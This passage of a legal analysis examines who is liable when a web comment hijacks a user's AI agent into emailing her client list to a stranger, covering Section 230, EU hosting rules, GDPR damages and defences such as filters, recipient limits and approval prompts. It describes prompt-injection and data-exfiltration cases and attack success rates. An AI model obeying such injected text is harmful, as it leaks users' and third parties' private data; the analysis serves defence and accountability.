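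The supplier would lose the immunity if it helped write the instructions. Alibaba Cloud could not have relied on Section 230 for the prompts it sent to a developer's agent, because they were its own words. Sites that use AI to summarise visitors' posts also risk losing the immunity. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that a platform's summary of user reviews may count as new content. If such a summary repeated the stranger's command, Ana's agent would be following text that the site had produced.

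A platform can also lose immunity by recommending a post. In the Third Circuit's *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the mother of a ten-year-old girl sued TikTok after its algorithm showed her daughter a video of people choking themselves, and the girl died copying it. The court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not cover them. It left open whether Section 230 protects a platform when a user finds a video by searching. Ana's agent opened the supplier's page because she asked it to, which is closer to a search. A social network that pushed hidden instructions into people's feeds, for their agents to read, would have a weaker claim to immunity. But several other appeals courts have protected recommendations, so the result could depend on where the victim sues.

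### The EU's hosting exemption

Under Article 6 of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for information it stores at a user's request if it doesn't know of the illegal activity or content. For damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it stays exempt only if it acts quickly to remove the content or block access to it.

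The supplier would probably meet these conditions until somebody complained. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post. A host doesn't lose the exemption just because it knows that strangers sometimes post illegal things (recital 22) or because it carries out careful checks of its own (Article 7).

A comment written to steal data should count as illegal content. The definition covers any information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or because of the activity it relates to. Regulators' categories don't yet mention agents. The nearest match is phishing, which Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists under fraud. Text that only praises a seller's product to agents would be harder to classify.

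Every host must give people a way to report such content. A report gives the host knowledge if a diligent host could tell from it that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination (Article 16). Giving the page's address and quoting its instruction to agents to send out client lists would probably be enough, but saying only that the page "attacks AI" would not.

Suppose the comment goes up on 1 March and makes ten agents leak data. A researcher sends the supplier a precise report on 5 March, but the supplier doesn't remove the comment until 20 March, and 30 more agents leak data in the meantime. The supplier is exempt from liability for the first ten leaks but probably not for most of the later 30. The later victims still need a rule of national law that makes the supplier liable, because losing the exemption does not create liability (recital 17).

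The exemption fits less well if the stranger breaks into the supplier's site and alters the page itself, because the supplier would then not be storing the text at a user's request. A victim might also argue that poor security on the site let the stranger in, though she would have to show that the supplier owed its visitors' agents a duty to prevent this.

The UK has kept a similar hosting exemption in its 2002 e-commerce regulations. Its Online Safety Act 2023 gives many services further duties over illegal content, but it exempts sites where visitors can only comment on the site's own material, and the supplier's site is probably one of them.

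### *Russmedia* and text without personal data

On 2 December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice limited the exemption from liability for hosts that are themselves controllers of personal data. The case, C-492/23, began in 2018, when an unidentified person posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia. The advertisement falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but a higher court reversed the award on the ground that Russmedia was only a host, according to the Court of Justice's press release on the ruling, *Data protection* (2025).

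The Court held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement and could not use the hosting exemption to avoid its duties under the GDPR. Russmedia should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and checked that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. Woods (2025) explains in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* that the Court relied partly on Russmedia's terms of use, which let it copy, modify and pass on what users posted. Russmedia was therefore publishing for its own commercial purposes as well as the advertiser's. Removing the advertisement promptly, which would normally have protected Russmedia, was not enough.

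This reasoning probably does not apply to the stranger's comment, which can tell agents to send "the client list" without naming Ana or any of her clients. The list then goes from her mailbox to the stranger without passing through the supplier's site, so the supplier is not a controller of it. Woods also notes that the ruling does not affect hosts' immunity for unlawful content as such, so the supplier could still rely on the ordinary exemption if Ana blamed it for hosting dangerous text.

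The answer changes if the stolen data ends up on the host's own pages. In 2025, researchers at the browser maker Brave showed that a comment on Reddit could make Perplexity's Comet post the user's email address and login code as a reply. A host in that position is publishing a victim's personal data, as Russmedia was. But the duty the Court imposed to check content before publication concerned sensitive data, such as information about health or sex life. That would include a clinic's patient list but probably not an ordinary client list.

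*Russmedia* may also indirectly affect hosts' liability for hidden instructions. Keller (2026), in *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia’s Reach in European Courts*, points out that a host can find sensitive data only by examining a much wider range of posts. Through that review, the host may learn of other illegal content and lose the exemption for claims outside the GDPR, despite the DSA's protection for careful checks. For example, a host that screened comments for medical details could find an instruction to steal files and then have to remove or block it.

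Keller considers several ways courts might limit the ruling. They might apply it only to sensitive data, or only to hosts whose terms claim unusually wide rights, although Russmedia's terms were fairly standard. They might also distinguish it because the Court interpreted the older e-Commerce Directive, whose wording on data protection differs from the DSA's. She finds none of these arguments entirely convincing on its own. UK courts don't have to follow the ruling, and Woods mentions an older Northern Ireland case, *CG v Facebook*, which suggested that hosts could use the exemption against data protection claims.

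### The vendor's argument for immunity

An AI vendor's best argument under Section 230 starts with the Act's definitions, which extend protection to makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or that can search, organise and forward it. An agent that reads and summarises a web page does much of this. The vendor would say that the leak would not have happened without the stranger's comment, so Ana is really complaining about its failure to screen out someone else's harmful text, just as Green complained about AOL.

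The vendor could add that filtering out injected instructions is a kind of content moderation, and that Congress did not want companies sued whenever a filter misses something. According to Crowell & Moring, a federal court in California held in *Ryan v. X* (2024) that a platform does not lose its immunity by using AI to moderate posts. The app maker could make the same arguments if Ana sued it.

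### Who created the harmful output

Ana first replies that the vendor's model wrote the command that sent her client list away, even though a stranger wrote the comment that led to it. Under Section 230, a company that is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information can't treat it as someone else's.

Justice Neil Gorsuch raised this distinction in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*. He suggested that an AI system that writes poetry or polemics does more than pick, choose, analyse or digest content, and that Section 230 does not protect what it writes. He offered this as an assumption while questioning a lawyer, and the Court decided the case without interpreting the statute. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks it does not protect chatbots' answers, according to Reason.

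A court relied on similar reasoning in March 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the fraudsters had typed a basic message and that Meta's AI tool had generated text and images for the advertisements. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without "inspiration from the scammers", but considered the language Meta's creation. On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he held that Section 230 did protect Meta against a claim that its algorithms had spread similar advertisements, because the fraudsters in that case had written everything.

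*Bouck* helps Ana because the judge did not attribute the AI's output to the outsider who prompted it. But it is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call its reasoning about Meta as a creator unprecedented among courts in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California. The investors also gained little from it, because Seeborg dismissed their case in June on the ground that federal securities law barred their state-law claims. In *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) describes this as a common pattern, in which the argument that defeats Section 230 ruins the rest of the case. Ana would have to avoid the same problem. For example, if she overstated the model's independence to call it a creator, she could make the leak look harder to foresee.

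The vendor would answer that its model created nothing of substance, since the stranger supplied the instruction and the address, and Ana supplied the list. This answer has some force. Unlike the fraudulent advertisements, which did harm through what they said, the list did harm because of where it was sent, so asking who wrote the words is an awkward way to decide this case.

### Whether the claim is about publishing

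Ana's second reply avoids that difficulty. She is complaining that the vendor's software sent out her own files, not that anyone showed her the comment, so she is not treating the vendor as the comment's publisher.

The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). The parents of two boys who died in a high-speed car crash sued the company behind Snapchat. They argued that the app's reward system and a filter that could display a user's speed on a photo together encouraged dangerous driving. The court allowed the claim because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product was independent of its role in publishing other people's content. In April 2026, Massachusetts' highest court also rejected a Section 230 defence when the state sued Meta over Instagram features allegedly designed to make children use the app compulsively, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts,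 Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*.

The vendor would emphasise that, as EFF explains, the parents in *Lemmon* could not have blamed Snap for publishing photos of other users speeding. Snap's filter could be dangerous without anyone else's content, but Ana's agent leaked the list only because it read the stranger's comment. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a man sued the dating app after adults he met there at 15 abused him. The Ninth Circuit rejected his design claims, reasoning that Grindr could have met the alleged duties only by monitoring what its users posted and keeping adults from communicating with children.

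Ana's chances therefore depend on what she says the vendor should have done. If she says it should have detected and removed the comment, her claim looks like Doe's. If she says the agent should have asked her before sending a file to a new address, the vendor could have met that duty without judging or hiding anything the stranger wrote. That claim should survive even if a court reads the immunity broadly.

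A claim that the vendor trained its model badly falls between the two. It sounds a little like a claim about screening, because training a model to resist outside instructions teaches it to treat some text differently. But the model can show a user the whole comment without obeying it, so the duty concerns the agent's actions more than what the vendor publishes.

*Anderson* helps Ana's case less than it seems to. She could argue that an agent's choices, like TikTok's recommendations, belong to the company that designed it. But the court was discussing choices about what to show people, and it relied on a Supreme Court case about free speech. Sending a private file to a thief is easier to explain as conduct than as expression. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, agrees with the outcome in *Anderson* but not with the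 court's reasoning.

AI companies have been cautious about using Section 230 as a defence. A source told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had not raised it in the lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, although the company had tried several other defences. No court is known to have decided whether Section 230 protects the maker of an agent that leaked data after reading someone else's text.

The vendor has even less protection in the EU. The hosting exemption covers information that a service stores at the request of the person who provided it, and the stranger never asked the vendor to store anything. A separate exemption for services that only transmit information, such as internet access providers, applies only if the service neither starts the transmission nor selects who receives it (Article 4). Ana's agent started the transmission, even if the stranger chose the address.

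### Bills to amend or repeal Section 230

The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2023, is the bill that would have helped Ana most against the vendor. It would have excluded claims involving generative AI from the immunity, making the arguments about creation and publishing irrelevant. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

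In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill becomes law. The supplier would then lose its immunity too. Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced a narrower bill, the Algorithm Accountability Act, in November 2025. It concerns physical injury linked to social media recommendations and would not help with leaked data. Neither bill is known to have become law by 5 December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends unless they pass first.

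Repealing Section 230 would not automatically make the supplier liable. American courts would have to decide what legal duty a website owes to people whose agents read its pages, a question the statute has mostly kept them from reaching. They would probably start by asking what the website's owner knew.

### A duty to remove text the host knows about

There is a good case for requiring a host to remove injected instructions once it has received a precise report. Only the host can take them down, and doing so is usually easy. A host that receives a defamation complaint may have to guess whether an accusation is true, but an instruction for agents to send private files to an outside address seldom raises such a question. EU hosts already have a strong reason to act on these reports, because they risk losing their exemption from liability if they don't.

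English law has accepted a comparable duty for land. In *Sedleigh-Denfield v O'Callaghan* (1940), a trespasser had laid a drainage pipe on the defendants' property without a proper guard. The defendants knew about the pipe and did nothing, and it later became blocked and flooded a neighbour's land. The House of Lords held them liable because they had let the danger continue when they could easily have dealt with it. A court would need to extend that duty a long way to cover a web page, since the case concerned neighbouring land and physical damage.

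In *Anderson*, Judge Paul Matey argued in a separate opinion that Section 230 protects a platform for hosting users' videos but not for distributing ones it knows could be harmful. On that view, a host that kept serving the stranger's comment after a clear warning might be liable. Most American courts still follow *Zeran*, but they sometimes enforce a host's own promise. The Ninth Circuit did so in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), where an employee had allegedly told a woman that the company would remove fake profiles of her. Careful hosts therefore have a reason to avoid making such promises.

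The main danger of a broader duty is that hosts would delete harmless text. Security researchers publish examples of injected instructions to help others recognise them, and an agent might obey an example in a tutorial. A company could also report a competitor's page to get it taken down. A host that received a report about a tutorial might do better to show the example as an image, or add a warning, than to delete the page.

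A duty to search for hidden instructions would be much harder to justify. The supplier saw nothing odd in the comment, and a small business can't test every comment against every agent its visitors might use. The host's duty should therefore begin when it receives a report that identifies the text and explains what it makes agents do. It should cover only leaks after the host has had reasonable time to respond. The host should keep a copy of the comment and the account records where the law allows, because deleting everything could destroy Ana's best evidence of who the stranger was.

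## Whether the leak could have been prevented, and by whom

The companies behind the agent can guard against text that would cause a leak before anyone writes it, whereas a host can usually act only after someone has reported it. The main claims against those companies depend on what they could reasonably have done. Whether a claimant alleges a design defect, carelessness or inadequate data security, they need much the same evidence: which defences existed, how well they worked, who controlled them and how much less useful they would have made the agent.

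### No complete cure

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and compared the problem to online scams. The statement appears in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, a 22 December post about its Atlas browser.

Two weeks earlier, David C, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, had explained why. His article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but David C doubts that they can fully repair a language model, because it processes instructions and data in the same way. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate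 the remaining risk.

In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) took a similar view in comments to NIST, the US standards agency: "No model will ever be perfectly robust to all adversarial inputs."

Some later results were more encouraging. No attack on the browser agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios, and the news site The Decoder suggested that the model might have solved the problem for browsers. In a newer browser test, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios without the company's extra safeguards and in none with them. In November, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security services and benefits from alarming results, but the vendors' own figures also show that some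 attacks still work.

A vendor can use this evidence to argue that nobody could have supplied a model immune to the stranger's comment. Someone might still have prevented Ana's leak by limiting what the agent could do after the attack succeeded, as David C and Anthropic both recommend.

Training and filtering make a successful attack less likely. Other defences are fixed rules in the software around the model, which work even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

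### Training the model and filtering what it reads

Training a model to resist attacks is mainly the AI vendor's job. OpenAI built an automated attacker, a language model that learns by trial and error how to hijack the agent in the company's Atlas browser. In one test, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and it instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent to ignore the kinds of attack the automated attacker had found, and gave the new version to all Atlas users. An app maker can usually only switch to a more resistant model.

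*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. Newer models can also be worse. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, noted that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injected instructions. An app maker therefore can't assume that an upgrade is safer, and if a vendor's new model does worse than its old one, claimants can point to the old one as an obvious alternative design.

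The vendor or the app maker can run filters, which are separate programs that check what an agent reads or what it is about to do. Anthropic uses one that inspects material returned by the agent's tools before the model acts on it. Anthropic reports that in a coding test with an automated attacker, the filter reduced the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%.

Filters have a basic weakness because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in countless ways. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. OpenAI has said that "AI firewalls", which sort incoming text into safe and malicious, usually miss fully developed attacks. One attack that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025 worked half the time in testing.

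Stricter filters also block more harmless material. If Ana's security adviser emailed her an example of an injected instruction, a strict filter might keep the app from reading the message. The app maker would have to weigh such mistakes, and the cost of checking everything, against the leaks the filter prevented.

### How often attacks succeed

Vendors differ in how much they publish about prompt injection. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published results for four kinds of agent work, OpenAI for one and Google for none. OpenAI has since released more. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 did well against attacks typed directly into a chat but worse against those that came through tools and outside content. GPT-6 Sol showed the same pattern in October. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13%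 on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI scored it at 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, which implies that about 2.9% of the indirect attacks worked.

The most detailed figures are for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September. (Its successor, Fable 5.2, followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

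| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Success rate without injection safeguards | Success rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 15 | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 scenarios | 0% |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios |
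| Coding with a stronger attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, in 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, in 36 scenarios |

The security firm Gray Swan built its benchmark with AI developers and government institutes in the UK and the US. It chose 1,804 attacks from public competitions because they worked on several models. On this benchmark, an attacker given 15 attempts has a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

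The coding result is much worse because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this unrealistically favourable to the attacker, since real attackers rarely know how their target works and they risk detection with each attempt. All the successful attacks in the test without safeguards went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a filter flags a request as a possible cyberattack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter, which was meant to prevent misuse by customers, had made the product easier for outsiders to hijack. A victim could reasonably treat the two models as one product, because Anthropic decided when to switch between them.

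The browser result with safeguards is the most reassuring, since no attack succeeded. Those safeguards filter what the agent reads and check what it is about to do. But Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model and then reused them, so a determined attacker might do better. The results also don't measure how often the safeguards block legitimate work, which a court would need to know to judge how burdensome they are.

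An app maker that buys only access to a model may not get all the safeguards that the vendor builds into its own products. Unless the app maker adds its own safeguards, the rates without them may be more relevant to its app.

Models have become more resistant to prompt injection over the past year, though changes in the tests make the improvement hard to measure. In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, an attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that in computer-use tests of Anthropic's latest model at the time, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

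Even the same model can get different scores on different versions of a test. Attacks on Opus 5 at first had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In Anthropic's September results, the rate was 4.8%, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added and the test conditions changed. A lawyer who quotes a success rate should therefore say which version of the test produced it.

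### Why a low rate can still mean many leaks

An attacker can target many agents at once without choosing a victim. In Anthropic's example, one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises them. The expected number of leaks is the number of times agents read the text multiplied by the chance of a leak each time.

Suppose agents read the stranger's comment 500,000 times, and each reading has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak. The expected number of leaks is 500,000 × 0.001 = 500. If each costs as much as Ana's, the total loss is 50 million. If the readings are independent, the stranger's chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of a leak per reading and N is the number of readings. For just 1,000 readings, that is about 63%, though anyone whose agent reads the comment once has only a 0.1% chance of a leak.

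The real rate could be lower, because Gray Swan selected strong attacks and an ordinary criminal's text might work less often. It could also be higher, because a skilled attacker could refine his text against a copy of the app before publishing it. In March, Anthropic told NIST that most criminals still made more money from deceptive emails and ransomware than they could from attacking agents. By August, criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

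Willison argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. The law is less strict, because courts also consider what a better defence would cost. But in a negligence claim against a vendor, the court should weigh that cost against the leaks the defence would prevent across all the vendor's customers. A one in a thousand risk that seems negligible for Ana could justify a large investment by a vendor with millions of users.

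### Restricting where data can go

With fixed limits on outgoing data, preventing a leak depends less on success rates. Anthropic calls outgoing traffic the "choke point" because stolen data has to pass through it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed. This prevents an agent from sending private information to an attacker as part of a specially made address.

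Such a limit failed in Anthropic's own chat app in 2026. Claude could open web addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned, but not ones it had made up. It could also open links on pages it had visited, and in July the researcher Ayush Paul showed that a hostile site could exploit this. According to Willison, Paul's test made Claude reveal a user's name, home city and employer.

Anthropic closed the gap without having to retrain the model, by preventing the page-fetching tool from following links on the pages it fetched. The change made Claude less useful for research that moves from one page to the next, but Anthropic evidently considered that acceptable. Anthropic also said it had already found the problem itself. If a real victim sued, a court would want to know when Anthropic found it and why the gap was still open when Paul tested it.

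In this case the AI vendor also made the app. Other app makers have had to fix similar problems. In January 2026, Willison described how an injected email could make the mail app Superhuman send an outsider the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones. The app's list of permitted sites included one an attacker could use to collect data. Superhuman treated the problem as urgent and fixed it. In 2025, the business software company Salesforce had left an expired domain on its own list. Researchers bought the domain and received customer data in a test. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped its agent from producing links to untrusted sites.

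These errors are easier to prove in court than a weakness in a model. An expert can show which site was on the list, who put it there and how much of a burden removing it would have been. An app maker that uses Anthropic's page-fetching tool can also limit the tool to sites it chooses, so it can't leave prevention entirely to the vendor.

### Separating commands from data by design

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps outside text from changing the agent's plan. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it converts the user's command into a program in a restricted language. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces security rules when the agent acts.

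For Ana's request, the program might open the supplier's page, summarise it and show her the summary. The stranger's comment could still make the summary inaccurate, but it couldn't add a step that searched her mailbox or sent a message. The software around the model provides this protection, so whoever builds the agent can apply it. Microsoft has developed a related method called FIDES, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

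This design works badly for tasks where outside text must determine the next step, such as "follow the instructions in the supplier's email". Someone also has to write rules about which data may go where. In the designers' tests, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of tasks, compared with 84% for one without it. Losing about one completed task in twelve might be acceptable for an agent that handles medical records, but less so for one that only sorts newsletters.

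An app maker could object that good results in a research test don't prove the method would work in a commercial mail app. That is a fair answer to a claim that every agent should already use CaMeL, but it is less convincing from a company that never considered any such design for an agent with access to sensitive data.

### Removing one of the conditions for a leak

A simpler defence is to deny the agent private data, outside content or a way to send data out. App makers can build this into the product, and users can sometimes do it themselves. OpenAI recommends using its browser agent in logged-out mode when a task doesn't require the user's accounts. If Ana's app had offered such a mode, she could have used it to summarise the supplier's page without putting her mailbox at risk.

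David C also describes a stricter rule, under which an agent that reads someone's text has only the privileges of the person who wrote it. While reading the stranger's comment, Ana's app would have had no more access to her mailbox than the stranger did. But the app also couldn't have compared the supplier's page with her earlier orders. The person who proposed the rule acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to the security news site The Record.

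Narrower limits preserve more of the agent's usefulness. An agent that needs to read email doesn't necessarily need to read all of it, as Anthropic pointed out to NIST. The Frontier Model Forum suggests allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. This would cause little trouble for a small firm that mostly writes to the same few dozen clients and suppliers, but it would be much more annoying for a sales team that writes to new people every day.

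### Asking the user before sending

An approval request lets the user stop a leak that the other defences missed. The app maker decides when the request appears and what it shows, and the user has to read it. OpenAI says its agents are designed to ask before certain important actions, such as sending an email, and tells users to check what information the agent is about to share.

People stop reading approval requests when they are too frequent, a problem Anthropic calls "consent fatigue". Anthropic told NIST that if every action needed approval, users might as well do the task themselves. The Frontier Model Forum is also concerned that some requests create only an illusion of oversight.

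These are good arguments against asking about every action, but an app can ask about only the riskiest ones. Suppose Ana's app takes 200 steps a day and two of them send information to an address she has never used. She could answer questions about those two in a few seconds.

OpenAI also advises users to give specific instructions instead of telling an agent to take whatever action is needed. Ana asked only for a summary, which makes it harder to argue that her request caused the leak.

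### The audit of Perplexity's Comet

A company can also look for these weaknesses before it sells a product. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes tests that Perplexity commissioned from the security firm in April 2025, before it launched the Comet browser. The testers demonstrated five attacks in which a user asked for a summary of a web page and the agent sent the user's Gmail messages to an outside server.

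Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. Trail of Bits doesn't explain how, but it recommends that companies treat outside content as less trustworthy than the user's commands, give agents only the permissions they need, and test them regularly with injected instructions. All of these are decisions for the company that builds the agent.

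The audit could help either side in a lawsuit. Perplexity paid for outside testing and acted on the results, as a careful company should. But it also learned from the audit that web content could make its agent give away private data. When Zenity Labs reported the calendar flaw that October, Comet still had unrestricted access to the user's local files. Perplexity could reply that the audit had exposed a risk to email, and that local files were a separate problem. A court would probably ask whether a company with those results should have checked what else the agent could reach.

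### Who could have applied each defence

| Defence | AI vendor | App maker | Deploying organisation or user | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | Yes | Mostly by choosing a better model | No | The model may refuse legitimate instructions |
| Filtering content and actions | Yes, in its own service | Yes | Sometimes, with an added product | False alarms and extra computing |
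| Restricting links and recipients | Yes, if it runs the tool | Yes | Yes, if the app has the setting | The agent can reach fewer sites and people |
| Separating commands from data | Yes, if it builds the agent | Yes | Rarely | Some tasks fail |
| Removing a condition for a leak | Yes, if it builds the agent | Yes | Yes, by giving the agent less access | The agent can do less |
| Asking before sending | Yes, if it builds the agent | Yes | Only by reading the request | Interruptions |

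The app maker has the widest choice of security defences, as does a vendor that sells a complete agent. A claimant suing either could therefore fairly easily identify a "reasonable alternative design", such as the same app with an approval step for new recipients. That step would probably have prevented Ana's leak even if the model had followed every instruction in the comment.

In a claim against a vendor that supplied only the model, she would need a comparison with a rival's model, which Gray Swan's results could provide. The gap between 1.0% for Fable 5.1 after 15 attempts and 24% or more for most models from other companies is wide enough to be useful evidence.

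The vendor would likely reply that a more resistant model may be less useful, which can matter even when both models come from the same company. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 0.28% of the time, about a ninth of the rate for Fable 5.1. But Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's underlying model as its most capable at the time, so a customer with difficult tasks might have had good reason to choose it. That customer would also have had more reason to use the safeguards.

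The same evidence helps show what the GDPR means by "appropriate" security. An organisation whose agent reads outside text and handles personal data shouldn't rely on training and filters alone, because the vendors' own tests show that some attacks get past them. It should have at least one fixed limit on what the agent can reach or send, and the limit should be stricter for medical files than for business contact details. David C recommends keeping logs that would reveal failed attempts, since an attacker will probably need several tries. Logs can also help the app maker stop an attack before it reaches more customers.

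Asking Ana before sending her client list to a stranger would have made the app only slightly less useful. The app maker may still argue that preventing the leak would have made its product useless, which might be true if the only solution were to cut the app off from her mailbox.

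## Whether a leak by itself is a loss the law compensates

Ana and her clients must show a loss that the law compensates, as well as prove that a missing approval step caused the leak. This requirement affects which defendant is worth suing. EU product liability law gives the clients a strict liability claim against the AI vendor and the app maker, but it does not treat the exposure of their data as damage. The GDPR does, though it works best against Ana's firm and the app maker. In the US, clients whose data nobody has misused yet may have no right to sue in federal court.

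Ana's firm has a different problem. Its loss of 100,000 is purely financial, and the law is reluctant to compensate such losses outside contract.

### Deleted and leaked data under the EU directive

Article 6 of the European Union's new product liability directive allows compensation only for death and personal injury, damage to property, and "destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes". Recital 20 describes such destruction or corruption as "distinct from data leaks". Recital 24 states that "pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination, should not by themselves trigger liability".

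A manufacturer may therefore have to pay if its agent deletes someone's family photos, but normally not if the agent emails them to a stranger. Even a claim for deletion fails if the owner can restore the data from a backup at no cost, or if the owner uses the data partly for work, as with an address book of friends and clients. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have covered such mixed-use data, because it excluded only data used exclusively for work, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows.

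The words "by themselves" mean that clients can still claim for harm on the list if a leak leads to it. Personal injury includes psychological harm, but only if it is medically recognised and certified, affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment (recital 21). A client who only worries about the leak has no claim under the directive, but one who develops an anxiety disorder after weeks of threatening calls could claim for therapy and lost income, and for the suffering itself where national law allows it. A woman whose violent former partner finds her leaked address and attacks her could also claim.

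Causation would be hard to prove in the first of these cases. The vendor would argue that an anxiety disorder is not a typical result of a security flaw, so the directive's presumption of causation does not apply. Money lost to a fraudster is probably not on the list, because it is a financial loss without damaged property. The older rules, including the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, don't cover leaked data either.

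### Fear of misuse under the GDPR

A claim for compensation under the GDPR needs an infringement, damage and a causal link between them. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), a man had subscribed to a German optician's newsletter, asked 13 days later to see the data it held on him, and claimed at least €1,000 when the optician refused. The Court of Justice confirmed that an infringement alone gives no right to compensation. The claimant has to prove actual harm beyond the infringement, but the harm doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

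Fear that leaked data may be misused can be a loss the law compensates. *Cybercrime* (2023), the Court's press release on the Bulgarian tax agency case, C-340/21, summarises the ruling that such fear can "in itself" be non-material damage, meaning harm other than financial or physical loss. A claimant can't simply assert that she is afraid, because the national court must check that her fear is well founded in the circumstances.

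The Court set the lower limit for compensable loss in *MediaMarktSaturn*, C-687/21, where the shop's staff recovered the misdirected documents within half an hour. According to the passage quoted by activeMind.legal, a "purely hypothetical risk" of misuse does not justify compensation, for example when no outsider has taken note of the data.

Ana's clients should pass this test, because the stranger wrote his comment to obtain lists like theirs and now has one. If he had mistyped the address and the message had bounced, their risk would be hypothetical. The risk from EchoLeak, which has no known victims, is also hypothetical. Many of these claims could depend on the app maker's records of what it sent and whether the message arrived.

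The facts of *Quirin Privatbank* (2025) are closer to those of an agent sending a message to the wrong person. An employee of a German bank had sent information about a job applicant to an outsider. The Court held that fear or annoyance can count as damage if the applicant proves that he felt it and suffered as a result. It also held that the amount can't depend on how badly the bank behaved, because damages are meant to compensate, not to punish (Allnutt and Becker, *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU*, 2026). An app maker that ignored repeated warnings would therefore owe Ana's clients no more than one that made an honest mistake.

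Claimants can also lose because of their own conduct. In *Brillen Rottler*, the Court said that a person who hands over data only to create a claim can't recover for losing control of it. An app maker might argue that the same applies to a user whose own letters leaked because she had given the agent broad permissions. That would go far beyond the ruling, which requires the claimant's conduct to be the determining cause of the damage. The argument wouldn't affect Ana's clients, who gave her their details for ordinary business.

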